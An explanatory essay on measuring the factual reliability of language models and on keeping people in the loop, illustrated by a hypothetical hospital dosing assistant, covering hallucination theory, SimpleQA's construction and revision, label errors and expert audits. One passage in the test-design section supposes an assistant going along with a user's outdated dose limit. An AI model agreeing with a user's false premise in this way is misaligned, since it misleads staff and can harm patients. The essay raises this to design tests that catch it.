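# Testing the factual reliability of AI models and keeping people on high-stakes decisions

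## What is tested, and why people stay involved

A language model is a computer program that produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow others. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and some of their answers to factual questions are false. A model's *factual reliability* is how often its factual statements are true, together with how often it declines to answer when it does not know. Organisations that depend on a model's answers commonly measure it on a *test set*, a fixed collection of questions with verified answers, and keep a person involved in any *high-stakes decision*, meaning one in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, rights, liberty or livelihood.

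A hypothetical hospital AI assistant answers typed questions about medicines from nurses, doctors and pharmacists, such as the maximum daily dose for a patient with weak kidneys or whether two drugs interact. The team that runs it has 1,000 test questions. A wrong answer about a brand name wastes a minute of someone's time, but a wrong dose can injure a patient. So the team needs to know how often the assistant is wrong and which of its wrong answers would reach a patient if nobody checked them.

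### Why a fluent answer can be false

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that the statements in this text are not labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent writing to learn from. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern. A model that has learned the form of a birthday sentence can write one that reads equally well with the right date or the wrong one. Fluency is therefore no evidence of truth, because the patterns that make text read well appear throughout the training data, while a particular fact may appear once or never.

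A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. NIST, the US standards institute, prefers "confabulation" in the Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and regards such statements as a natural result of how these models work.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

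They also worked out why errors of this sort should be expected. Mix true statements half and half with random false ones of the same form, and use the model as a sorter: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. If the sorting goes badly, the model's own output must go badly too:

share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap

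The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities are off around that threshold, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves it small. The ratio is also tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model sorts right dates from wrong ones no better than a coin toss, getting half of them wrong, the formula implies that it will produce false dates nearly every time.

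*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a rough minimum for how often a model fresh from pretraining will get arbitrary facts wrong. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a fair estimate of the share that the sample missed. So if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The bound covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about things that follow rules, like arithmetic. A model can also avoid these errors by *abstention*, a reply that gives no answer, which is why OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

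On this account, a model should be much more reliable on the dose limit for a common painkiller, which many pages repeat, than on an interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs. It probably is, but frequent repetition can also cause errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, collected what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them in its training text. For example, GPT-3, a model of that period, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formally analyses a related error, in which a model favours a familiar pairing over the right one because it occurs more often in the training text, even though the wording of the question favours the right one. In the hospital, that could mean giving the usual adult dose when asked about a child.

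### Truth, groundedness and calibration

Suppose the hospital's dosing guide still lists a limit of 40 mg for some drug, and the regulator has since cut the limit to 20 mg. (Drug and figures are invented.)

The statement "The limit is 20 mg" is true if it agrees with the world, whatever is printed in the guide. Test builders have to decide how strictly to apply this standard. Lin and colleagues applied it literally, so they counted a claim as false if it holds only within a belief system, such as the claim that Libras have friendly personalities.

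*Groundedness* is whether a given source supports a statement. An assistant that reads the guide and answers "40 mg" has given a fully grounded but dangerous answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with that model in 2023, calls the two failures closed-domain and open-domain hallucination. A summary that includes something missing from the article is a closed-domain hallucination, while a false claim about the world, made without reference to a particular source, is an open-domain one. OpenAI measured the two separately and found that GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

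*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so it can only be measured across many answers. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. OpenAI ran this check in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) and found that its models consistently overstated their confidence. Calibration can also get worse during *post-training*, the later stage in which developers adjust a model with human feedback. On a set of multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. This result covers only one model and one set of questions, but the public uses the post-trained version.

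Good calibration doesn't make an answer safe. A perfectly calibrated assistant that gives drug doses with 95% confidence will get about one dose in twenty wrong.

### What the model may consult

In a *closed-book test* the model answers from memory, using only what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who has to memorise everything before the exam. One closed-book question in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

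A test with search gives the model a search tool, so it also measures whether the model finds the right pages and combines them properly. The same suite has a question about the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years, which requires information from several pages. In a test on supplied documents, such as *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the model receives a document with a user's request and has to write a long answer that stays within the document. This format measures groundedness, so if the document is wrong, a model can score full marks by repeating the mistake.

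Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, ran fifteen models through all of these. Four of them, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Closed-book | With search | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |

Each column uses different questions, so the difference between a model's scores in two columns doesn't show how much search helps. The rankings are more informative. OpenAI's o3 came fourth of fifteen both from memory and with search, but fourteenth on supplied documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest document score (within the margin of error of two others) and the lowest search score. Newer models have since replaced these, but there is no obvious reason to expect one ranking to predict another now. An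 abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, so a model with a low closed-book score may not have made many false statements.

Including a text in the prompt can help a model even if it was trained on that text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models called nanochat and found that accuracy rose sharply when the prompt included a passage from their pretraining data that contained the answer. The relative gain was smaller for larger models. If the hospital's assistant reads the dosing guide before it answers, a closed-book score, measured without the guide, is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be.

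### Where the practice came from

The early question collections had a different purpose. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a program could find the answer to a question in a text. It matched some 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites with documents from Wikipedia and the wider web, six per question on average. The best program tested scored 40%, against about 80% for a person.

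Three years later, Roberts and colleagues turned TriviaQA from a reading test into a measure of what a model asserts unaided. They trained T5, a Google model, on only the questions and answers from TriviaQA and two other collections, then tested it without the documents. Its score on TriviaQA's test questions rose from 29% for the version with 220 million parameters to 50% for the one with 11 billion. They also remarked that T5 gave realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

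Lin and colleagues then wrote questions to draw out false answers. They tried questions on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they didn't try on the model first. The best model answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models generally did worst.

That last finding is now dated. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported large gains after post-training, but it had not checked whether the post-training data included TruthfulQA questions. Lin and colleagues had suggested that training with an objective other than imitation would help more than making models larger. By 2024 OpenAI considered TriviaQA too easy for leading models and built SimpleQA as a harder successor.

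Developers and standards bodies advise keeping a person involved. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI called for "great care" with model outputs in high-stakes contexts. It listed possible protocols, such as human review, grounding in additional context, or avoiding such uses, and left the choice to whoever builds the application. NIST's voluntary Profile gives the example of a confabulated summary of patient information that could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or the wrong treatment. NIST adds that this risk may especially need monitoring when a system informs consequential decisions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), lists additional human review, tracking and documentation among the Profile's remedies.

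Both bodies also described why review might fail. OpenAI warned in the system card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find a model right on subjects they know begin to trust it on others. NIST discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and notes that a model may support a wrong answer with false citations or plausible reasoning steps. A pharmacist who has reviewed hundreds of correct doses from the assistant may likewise start to check them less carefully.

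### The chain of steps

Put together, testing and review form a sequence. For the hospital it would run like this:

1. The team writes questions that resemble what staff ask.
2. A pharmacist verifies the *reference answer* to each, which is the answer stored with the question and used as the standard of correctness.
3. The team runs the model on all 1,000 questions, ideally with the same documents and tools that it has on the wards.
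4. A *grader* marks each reply as correct, wrong or not attempted. The grader can be a person or a program, and when it is itself a language model the usual name is *LLM judge*.
5. From the marks the team estimates how often the assistant errs. *Accuracy* is correct answers as a share of all questions, abstentions included; the *error rate* is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model attempted.
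6. The team decides what a person checks before anyone acts on it. The rule for this is called *routing*. It might send every maximum dose to a pharmacist and let brand names through.
7. Errors that turn up in use go back into the test set as new questions.

A mistake near the start carries through to the end. Suppose the stored answer for that invented drug is still 40 mg when it should be 20 mg. The grader then marks "20 mg" wrong and "40 mg" correct, so the error rate is too high if the assistant tends to answer "20 mg" and too low if it tends to answer "40 mg". If the rate is too low, the team may conclude that a whole class of dose questions no longer needs a pharmacist.

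The seventh step has a precedent in GPT-4's development. To measure open-domain hallucination, OpenAI collected real-world outputs that had been flagged as not factual, reviewed them, wrote factual versions where it could, and tested new models against the resulting set. Such a set can include only errors that somebody noticed, so if a nurse accepts a wrong dose and nobody spots it later, the question that led to it is never added.

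## Writing questions and verifying their answers

A wrong stored answer, such as 40 mg where the true limit is 20 mg, makes every later step unreliable, so test builders put much of their effort into keeping such errors out. Current practice goes back largely to SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explain how OpenAI's annotators, whom the company calls AI trainers, wrote the questions. A typical one asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The trainers worked under these rules:

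- A question must have a single, indisputable answer. Asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met is not good enough, because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be right. The trainer has to ask for the city or the company.
- The answer must not change over time. A question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* has to name a season. Trainers could not simply add "as of 2023", which OpenAI thought would make the set contrived.
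- The trainer must link to a web page that supports the answer, and the question must have been answerable by the end of 2023.
- At least one of four model replies must be wrong. The trainer marked replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and wrote a new question if none of them was wrong.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the stored answer. OpenAI threw out the question if the two answers differed, or if the second trainer said that it had more than one answer or that its answer could change over time. OpenAI also required the trainers' sources to come from at least two different websites. ChatGPT flagged draft questions that broke a rule, for instance by leaving out a unit, and checked whether the two trainers' answers matched.

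The blind second answer is probably the most effective check here. A pharmacist who only has to confirm "40 mg" may approve it without looking it up, whereas one who has to find the limit from scratch may answer 20 mg. The rule about two websites offers less protection than it seems to, because both sites can repeat the same mistake. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, and many other sites copy from it.

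OpenAI then measured what had slipped through. It drew 1,000 questions at random and had a further trainer answer them. ChatGPT, acting as the grader, marked 56 of these answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues went through all 56 by hand:

| Why the grader marked the answer wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader made a mistake | 15 |
| The trainer answered incompletely, for example with a year but no month | 7 |
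| The trainer contradicted the source he or she cited | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |

That makes 2.8% of the sample, and Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of the whole set is faulty. The most common fault was ambiguity, such as asking for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. In other cases, reputable sources disagreed, as they did about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, or a question had more than one right answer. One such question was about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

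The estimate assumes that the grader never passed a wrong answer. It also misses any mistake that all three trainers took from the same page, so the true share may be somewhat higher. *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists, used a similar method and found a similar share. Someone other than the author checked every item, and an audit of 481 questions found 8 faulty ones (1.7%), again mostly because of ambiguous wording. The auditors compared each answer with the Wikipedia table it came from, so they would have missed any error in the table itself.

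At a rate of 3%, about 30 of the hospital's 1,000 questions would be faulty. If the assistant's true error rate is 2%, it gets 20 questions wrong, so the test contains more mistakes than the assistant makes.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

A group at Google went back over OpenAI's set. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it by more than three quarters:

| Step | Questions left |
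|---|---|
| SimpleQA as OpenAI released it | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions too similar in meaning | 2,871 |
| Remove questions too similar in wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 1,117 |
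| Remove conflicting sources, numbers | 1,073 |
| Add accepted ranges to numbers | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all leading models got right | 1,000 |

Most of the cuts were made for reasons other than wrong answers. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, 8 about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and 7 that asked for the season and episode of something in *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the annotators' incentives led to this repetition. An annotator who finds one obscure list of dates can write dozens of acceptable questions from it. Each question may be sound, but the Colombian ones make up 2.7% of the set, so a model that knows little about Colombian local history loses marks repeatedly for the same gap.

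The largest cut after that removed 809 questions to respect web publishers' wishes. This changes which topics the test covers, but it does not reflect the quality of the questions.

Haas and colleagues removed only 145 questions because of conflicting sources. They compared the reference pages with what several models found through web search. If the answer was a name, place or date, they corrected it if they could and dropped the question if the sources pointed to different answers. If the answer was a number, they dropped the question if the sources' figures differed from the stored one by more than 5%.

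Those 145 are 12% of the 1,218 questions remaining at that point, four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%. Part of the difference must come from a stricter check, since a question can pass three trainers even though its sources disagree. Another probable cause is that Haas and colleagues, when choosing among similar questions, preferred ones that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and a model is more likely to be marked wrong when the stored answer is faulty.

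The accepted ranges fix a different problem, which is that SimpleQA's grader required numbers to match to the last significant figure. A model that said 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 was marked wrong because the stored answer was 8,282. The revised set accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Counts up to 50 must still match exactly, but figures up to about 10,000 may be off by roughly 1%, and larger ones by roughly 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised the combined score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the best model on the test, from 56.5% to 58.4%, so nearly two points of its apparent error had come from how the reference answers were written.

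In medicine, the size of a number is a poor guide to how much tolerance to allow when grading an answer. A dose limit of 12,000 units needs an exact match even though the number is large, while a question about a drug's half-life could reasonably accept a range, because good sources give different values. The hospital's pharmacist would have to set the tolerance for each question.

### Questions drafted by a program

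Writing and verifying questions by hand takes a lot of labour, and the questions go out of date. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used an AI agent to draft its questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote, filtered and revised 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. It worked from authoritative publications, in their latest editions where possible. Each question had to make sense without the source, require expert knowledge, and have one short, exact answer.

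The agent repaired some drafts that broke these rules and deleted others. One draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the agent revised the question to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a draft asking how much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents per pound, because it judged the question too ambiguous.

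This method lets Artificial Analysis add a new field or refresh an old one without hiring dozens of annotators, because people are needed only to review and validate. However, it has no equivalent of SimpleQA's blind second answer from a different website. A question drafted from a dosing guide takes its answer from that guide, so if the guide still gives an outdated dose of 40 mg, that dose becomes the reference answer. Good sources make such errors rarer, but Jackson and colleagues report neither an audit comparable to OpenAI's nor the share of faulty answers, so their set's error rate can't be compared with SimpleQA's. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 alone could favour models from the same family, whose phrasing may resemble that of the questions.

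An automated method can partly check questions against the wider web. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions from Wikipedia pages and then put each question to a model with access to Google Search. If the search turned up several possible answers, or the model needed clarification, they discarded the question and everything else about the same fact. This reduced 5,000 candidate facts to about 2,200. A final check by hand removed fewer than 2% of those.

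### Why hard questions collect faulty answers

SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience all select questions that are difficult for models. This is useful because a test that every model passes can't show which is better. But a grader can mark a reply wrong either because the model doesn't know the fact or because the reference answer is faulty, so selecting questions that models fail also keeps questions with faulty reference answers.

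In a set of 10,000 questions where 1% have a wrong reference answer, a model that correctly answers 80% of the sound questions will fail 1,980 of those 9,900. It will also be marked wrong on all 100 faulty questions, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If a team keeps only the questions the model failed, 100 of the remaining 2,080, or 4.8%, are faulty. The filtering has raised the share of faulty questions almost fivefold without adding any errors. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95.2% on the filtered set.

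The better the model used as a filter, the worse this gets, because fewer sound questions remain to dilute the faulty ones:

| Sound questions the model gets right | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,980 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 495 | 100 | 16.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50.3% |

A general formula covers all such cases. In the notation of Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, it is θ = πc/f, or in words:

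faulty share afterwards = faulty share before × share of faulty questions kept ÷ share of all questions kept

For the model with 80%, that is 1% × 100% ÷ 20.8% = 4.8%. The 100% assumes that the model never matches a faulty answer. If it matched the faulty answers as often as the sound ones, only 20 of the 100 would be kept, and the faulty share would stay at 1%. Real models fall between these two cases because they occasionally match a wrong reference answer, especially when their training text repeats the same mistake, as it might with a dose limit that a regulator cut only recently.

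Guo measured the effect on photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images, and researchers have twice had people relabel the 50,000 images in its validation set. By the more thorough relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. One standard image classifier gets a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those have wrong labels. When Guo kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were clear pictures of a single, correctly labelled object, which is what someone building a hard test wants.

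With these numbers, the formula implies that only about a fifth of all the wrong labels survived the strictest filter. The classifiers therefore matched wrong labels quite often, presumably because they had learned from labels with similar errors. The share of wrong labels among the remaining images still rose, because the filter removed correctly labelled images much faster.

There is no reason to expect the same percentages for factual questions as for photographs. The evidence from text is thinner but points the same way. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a small hand check of TriviaQA, the older trivia set. The reference answer was incorrect for 3 of 25 questions that a model had got wrong and for none of 25 that it had got right. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) looked at SST-2, a set of film-review snippets labelled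 positive or negative. A strong model gave 45 of the stored labels a particularly low probability, and 75% of these were wrong.

A stricter filter does more damage. SimpleQA's was mild, since it kept a question if at least one of four replies was wrong, and the GPT-4 models of the time failed many sound questions. Epoch AI, a research group that still runs the revised set on new models in 2026, reports in its *SimpleQA Verified* documentation that the questions then went through a partial filter against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last cut in that process, from 1,073 questions to 1,000, can't have mattered much, because even if all 73 discarded questions were sound, a faulty share of 3% would rise only to 3.2%.

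Filtering for images that a model gets wrong doesn't always concentrate label errors. ImageNet-A consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but when Guo checked its labels, about 10% were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. After the filtering, people selected clear images of single objects, which may have removed many of the bad labels. The classifier could also choose among only 200 of the 1,000 possible labels, and Guo found that filters restricted in this way concentrate errors less. Faulty labels also don't always change model rankings much. In one half of ImageNet-Hard, another filtered set, 32% of the images have no correct label, but when Guo rescored models on that half with better labels, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

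Questions that good models fail are more likely to contain mistakes, which makes the filter harmful but also useful for finding those mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tried its mathematics questions on five models and sent those that no model had solved back to the people who wrote them for another review. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, also used a trial run this way, sending 462 suspicious questions back to experts, who corrected 112 of them and revised the reference answer in 78 cases. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, reviewed every question that at least one strong model had got wrong in 15 existing test sets. It removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions overall, and 18.2% of those in MedAraBench, a medical set.

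That last figure should worry a hospital that plans to download a medical test and trust it.

However, rechecking only the failures biases the score upward, because a corrected answer can turn a failure into a pass but nobody looks again at the questions the assistant passed. If the assistant and the reference answer both give the outdated 40 mg, the mistake stays hidden. So the hospital's pharmacists should recheck the questions the assistant failed and a random sample of those it passed.

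### How reliable are specialists?

It is easy to look up who won an award, but whether two drugs interact in elderly patients may depend on several trials that disagree. Asking a specialist works less well than one might hope. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists on statements from long research reports written by AI systems that search the web.

The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant area. They proposed the research questions themselves and picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. For about 40 claims per report, they then judged whether the published evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open.

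Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the rest. The final test set had 143 of these, including 120 with a planted error. The researchers planted each error by altering a genuine sentence, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an important qualification. This saved work because they only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error, rather than research the subject from scratch. The other 23 were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had checked against the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

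Working alone, they judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Even if they wrongly rejected every sound claim, they misjudged at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. They had also reported high confidence in their answers.

The result mainly shows how easily a specialist overlooks an error in a plausible text, not that 39% of expert-made reference answers are wrong. Planted errors made up 84% of the hidden claims, so a student who called everything unsupported would have scored 84%. Among the other claims in the test set, only 27% were unsupported. The sample of people was also very small, since 15 reports at three per student implies five students. Each claim had only one labeller, without the blind second answer that SimpleQA used. Huang and colleagues doubt that a second labeller would have helped much, because in a pilot, annotators from even a slightly different speciality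 tended to defer to the main one. Checking a short answer against a known page is far easier, and an audit like OpenAI's is better evidence about questions of that kind.

The study then tried a procedure called *audit-then-score*, which treats every reference answer as open to challenge:

1. A program checks each claim and gives its verdict with evidence.
2. Where the verdict differs from the stored answer, the specialist compares the reasons on both sides and changes the answer only if the program's are stronger.
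3. Only after these corrections do the researchers score the program against the stored answers.

The students went through this three times, each time with a more capable program; the last two were versions of DeepFact's own checker. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. (The often-quoted "four rounds" include the unaided one at the start.) The percentages that Huang and colleagues give for the first audit convert into these numbers of claims:

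| Student alone | Program | Student after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The program alone was right on 104 claims (73%), so student and program together did better than either. The students kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the program wrong, so they were not simply deferring to it. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, a weakness of any procedure that starts from a disagreement.

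Huang and colleagues take this to show that specialists are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers. They may be right, but the study had no group that rechecked the claims without a program's help. The audit rounds took just over a third of all the expert time, so some of the gain may be due to the extra hours. Scoring a program against answers it helped to revise is also circular. The researchers admit that the answers could drift towards a program's tendencies, and plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

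Huang and colleagues also have some evidence about ordinary expert labels, without planted errors. They sampled 200 labels from ExpertQA, an older dataset in which experts rated sentences from AI answers. The verdicts of DeepFact's checker differed from 90 of these labels. The researchers set aside 14 of the 90 as impossible to verify and gave 30 of the remaining 76 to new specialists, who saw neither the old label nor the checker's verdict. The specialists agreed with the checker in 28 cases. If that ratio held for all 76, about a third of the sampled labels would be doubtful. The sample was not typical, since the original experts had called half of its sentences definitely incorrect. The new specialists could also use search engines and language models, which may have made them more likely to agree with the checker. ExpertQA doesn't record why its experts chose each label, so there was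 often no way to settle who was right.

The hospital can avoid that last problem with little effort if the pharmacist who writes "20 mg" also notes the source, its date and the reason for preferring it to the old guide. Anyone who later disputes the answer can then check the source and the reasoning.

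## Fitting the test to its use and keeping it valid

A test set with flawless reference answers can still measure the wrong thing. To make answers easy to verify, SimpleQA included only questions with one correct answer that doesn't change over time. That excluded much of what hospital staff would ask, because dose limits change and a nurse who asks which painkillers are safe with a blood thinner needs several right answers. Since every SimpleQA question had an answer, a high score is also no evidence that a model can handle a question that has none.

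AA-Omniscience is closer to the job because health is one of its six fields. But it is still a closed-book test, since models take it without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

A model's general reputation can also mislead a buyer. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built a test called CitizenQuery-UK from questions about public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that smaller models in many cases did about as well as large closed ones such as ChatGPT, at lower cost. Elena Simperl, the institute's director of research, argued that models answering citizens should keep closely to authoritative sources such as gov.uk, the government's website. A closed-book trivia test can't measure whether a model does that.

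### Building the hospital's own set

The best test questions are ones that staff really ask. Before the assistant goes live, the team can draw questions at random from enquiries to the hospital pharmacy. Later, it can draw them from the assistant's logs. It should remove patients' details but leave in the abbreviations and spelling mistakes. If forty nurses asked the same question, the test needs only one copy, but the team should record that forty people asked it, because a wrong answer would reach all of them.

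Before seeing any of the assistant's replies, a pharmacist then labels each question by topic and by the harm that a wrong answer could do. The labels let the team include more of the most dangerous questions, which may be rare. Suppose that 5% of staff questions are about children's doses, and that the assistant gets 4% of those wrong but only 1% of everything else. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 50 on children's doses, with about two errors among them, which is too few to learn much from. If the team instead uses 200 questions on children's doses and 800 others, it can expect about eight errors on children's doses.

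The larger group distorts the overall rate, though. The set now produces 16 errors in 1,000 questions, or 1.6%, but staff would meet fewer. Weighting each group by its real share corrects this:

5% × 4% + 95% × 1% = 1.15%

The team should report the 4% as well, because the average hides it.

A second pharmacist answers each question without seeing the first one's answer, as in SimpleQA. For children's doses, both should be paediatric pharmacists, since a colleague from another speciality may defer to the specialist.

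The set also needs questions that have no straightforward answer:

| Staff member's question | Problem | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is the maximum dose of this drug for a newborn? | Nobody has established one | Explains this and refers the question to a specialist |
| The limit is 40 mg, so can I give two 20 mg tablets? | The limit is now 20 mg | Corrects the limit |
| What dose should the patient in bed 4 have? | The patient's weight and kidney function are missing | Asks for them |
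| What does this drug interact with? (The name is invented.) | There is no such drug | Reports no match and asks for the spelling |

An assistant that tends to go along with the user could answer "yes" to the second question even if it gives the right limit when asked directly. Unanswerable questions are also harder to verify than ordinary ones. A pharmacist can look up a limit on one page, but has to search widely before concluding that nobody has set one, and a new study could later make the question answerable. The report needs to list the results for these questions separately, because the team chooses how many to include, and a set full of them would give a high score to an assistant that refuses everything.

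Finally, the team has to test the assistant that staff will use. In an earlier trial in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model. Google objected that the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models and reached them in a way that isn't representative of how most people use AI. It retested the same claims on the Gemini website and reported that they were "consistently debunked". Google ran the retest only after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result can't show what the website would have answered earlier. But Full Fact acknowledged that it can't tell which versions people are using in apps or online. A hospital can find out which version its staff are using, at least if its supplier agrees to announce every change of model.

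### From short answers to long ones

Test builders like short answers because they are easy to mark. But a nurse may ask a model for everything she should know before giving a drug, and get four paragraphs. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested whether a model that gets a fact right in one format, short or long, also gets it right in the other.

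The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. For each topic, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for the same five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found faults in 2%, mostly short questions that nobody could answer without the article. Then 16 small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered the short and long questions. A Gemini model graded the replies and agreed with a human marker on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

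Almost every model did better on the short questions. The averages were not far apart, as most models scored between 30% and 50% in both formats. But averages can hide a lot of switching. Depending on the model, only 73–78% of facts had the same result both times, so about a quarter were right in one format and wrong in the other. Take a model that gets 45% right when asked briefly and 40% in long answers, with the same result for 75% of facts (figures chosen to fit those ranges). Its facts must divide like this:

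| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong when asked alone | 10% | 45% |

The two averages differ by five points, but a third of the facts the model gets right when asked about each one separately are wrong in its long answer.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues present another number as their most critical finding. They subtract the share of facts a model got wrong in both formats from the share it got right in both, and the result is negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51. But this number always equals short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1. (In the table, 30% − 45% and 45% + 40% − 100% both give −15%.) A negative result therefore means only that the model was wrong more often than right across the two formats.

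Accuracy in the long answers also fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that each additional request makes it harder for the model to retrieve the facts, but part of the fall may be due to harder later questions. Most models scored 50% or less on the short questions, so 51.3% is surprisingly high for a fact inside a long answer. This could be because the model that wrote the questions began with the best-known fact about each topic. The researchers also describe an effect they call momentum, in which the fifth answer was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, against a baseline of 30%. The choice of topics may explain some of this too, since a model that knows four facts about a famous topic probably knows the fifth.

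They also regard 73–78% as an intrinsic property of modern language models, which is a broad conclusion to draw from 16 small models. The hospital would probably buy a much larger model, in which the switching could be rarer. It can check this easily by putting five verified questions about one drug into a single request and comparing the answers with those the assistant gave to each question alone. If the team shuffles the order between runs, it can also tell whether the fifth answer is worse because of its position or because the question is harder.

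### When test questions leak

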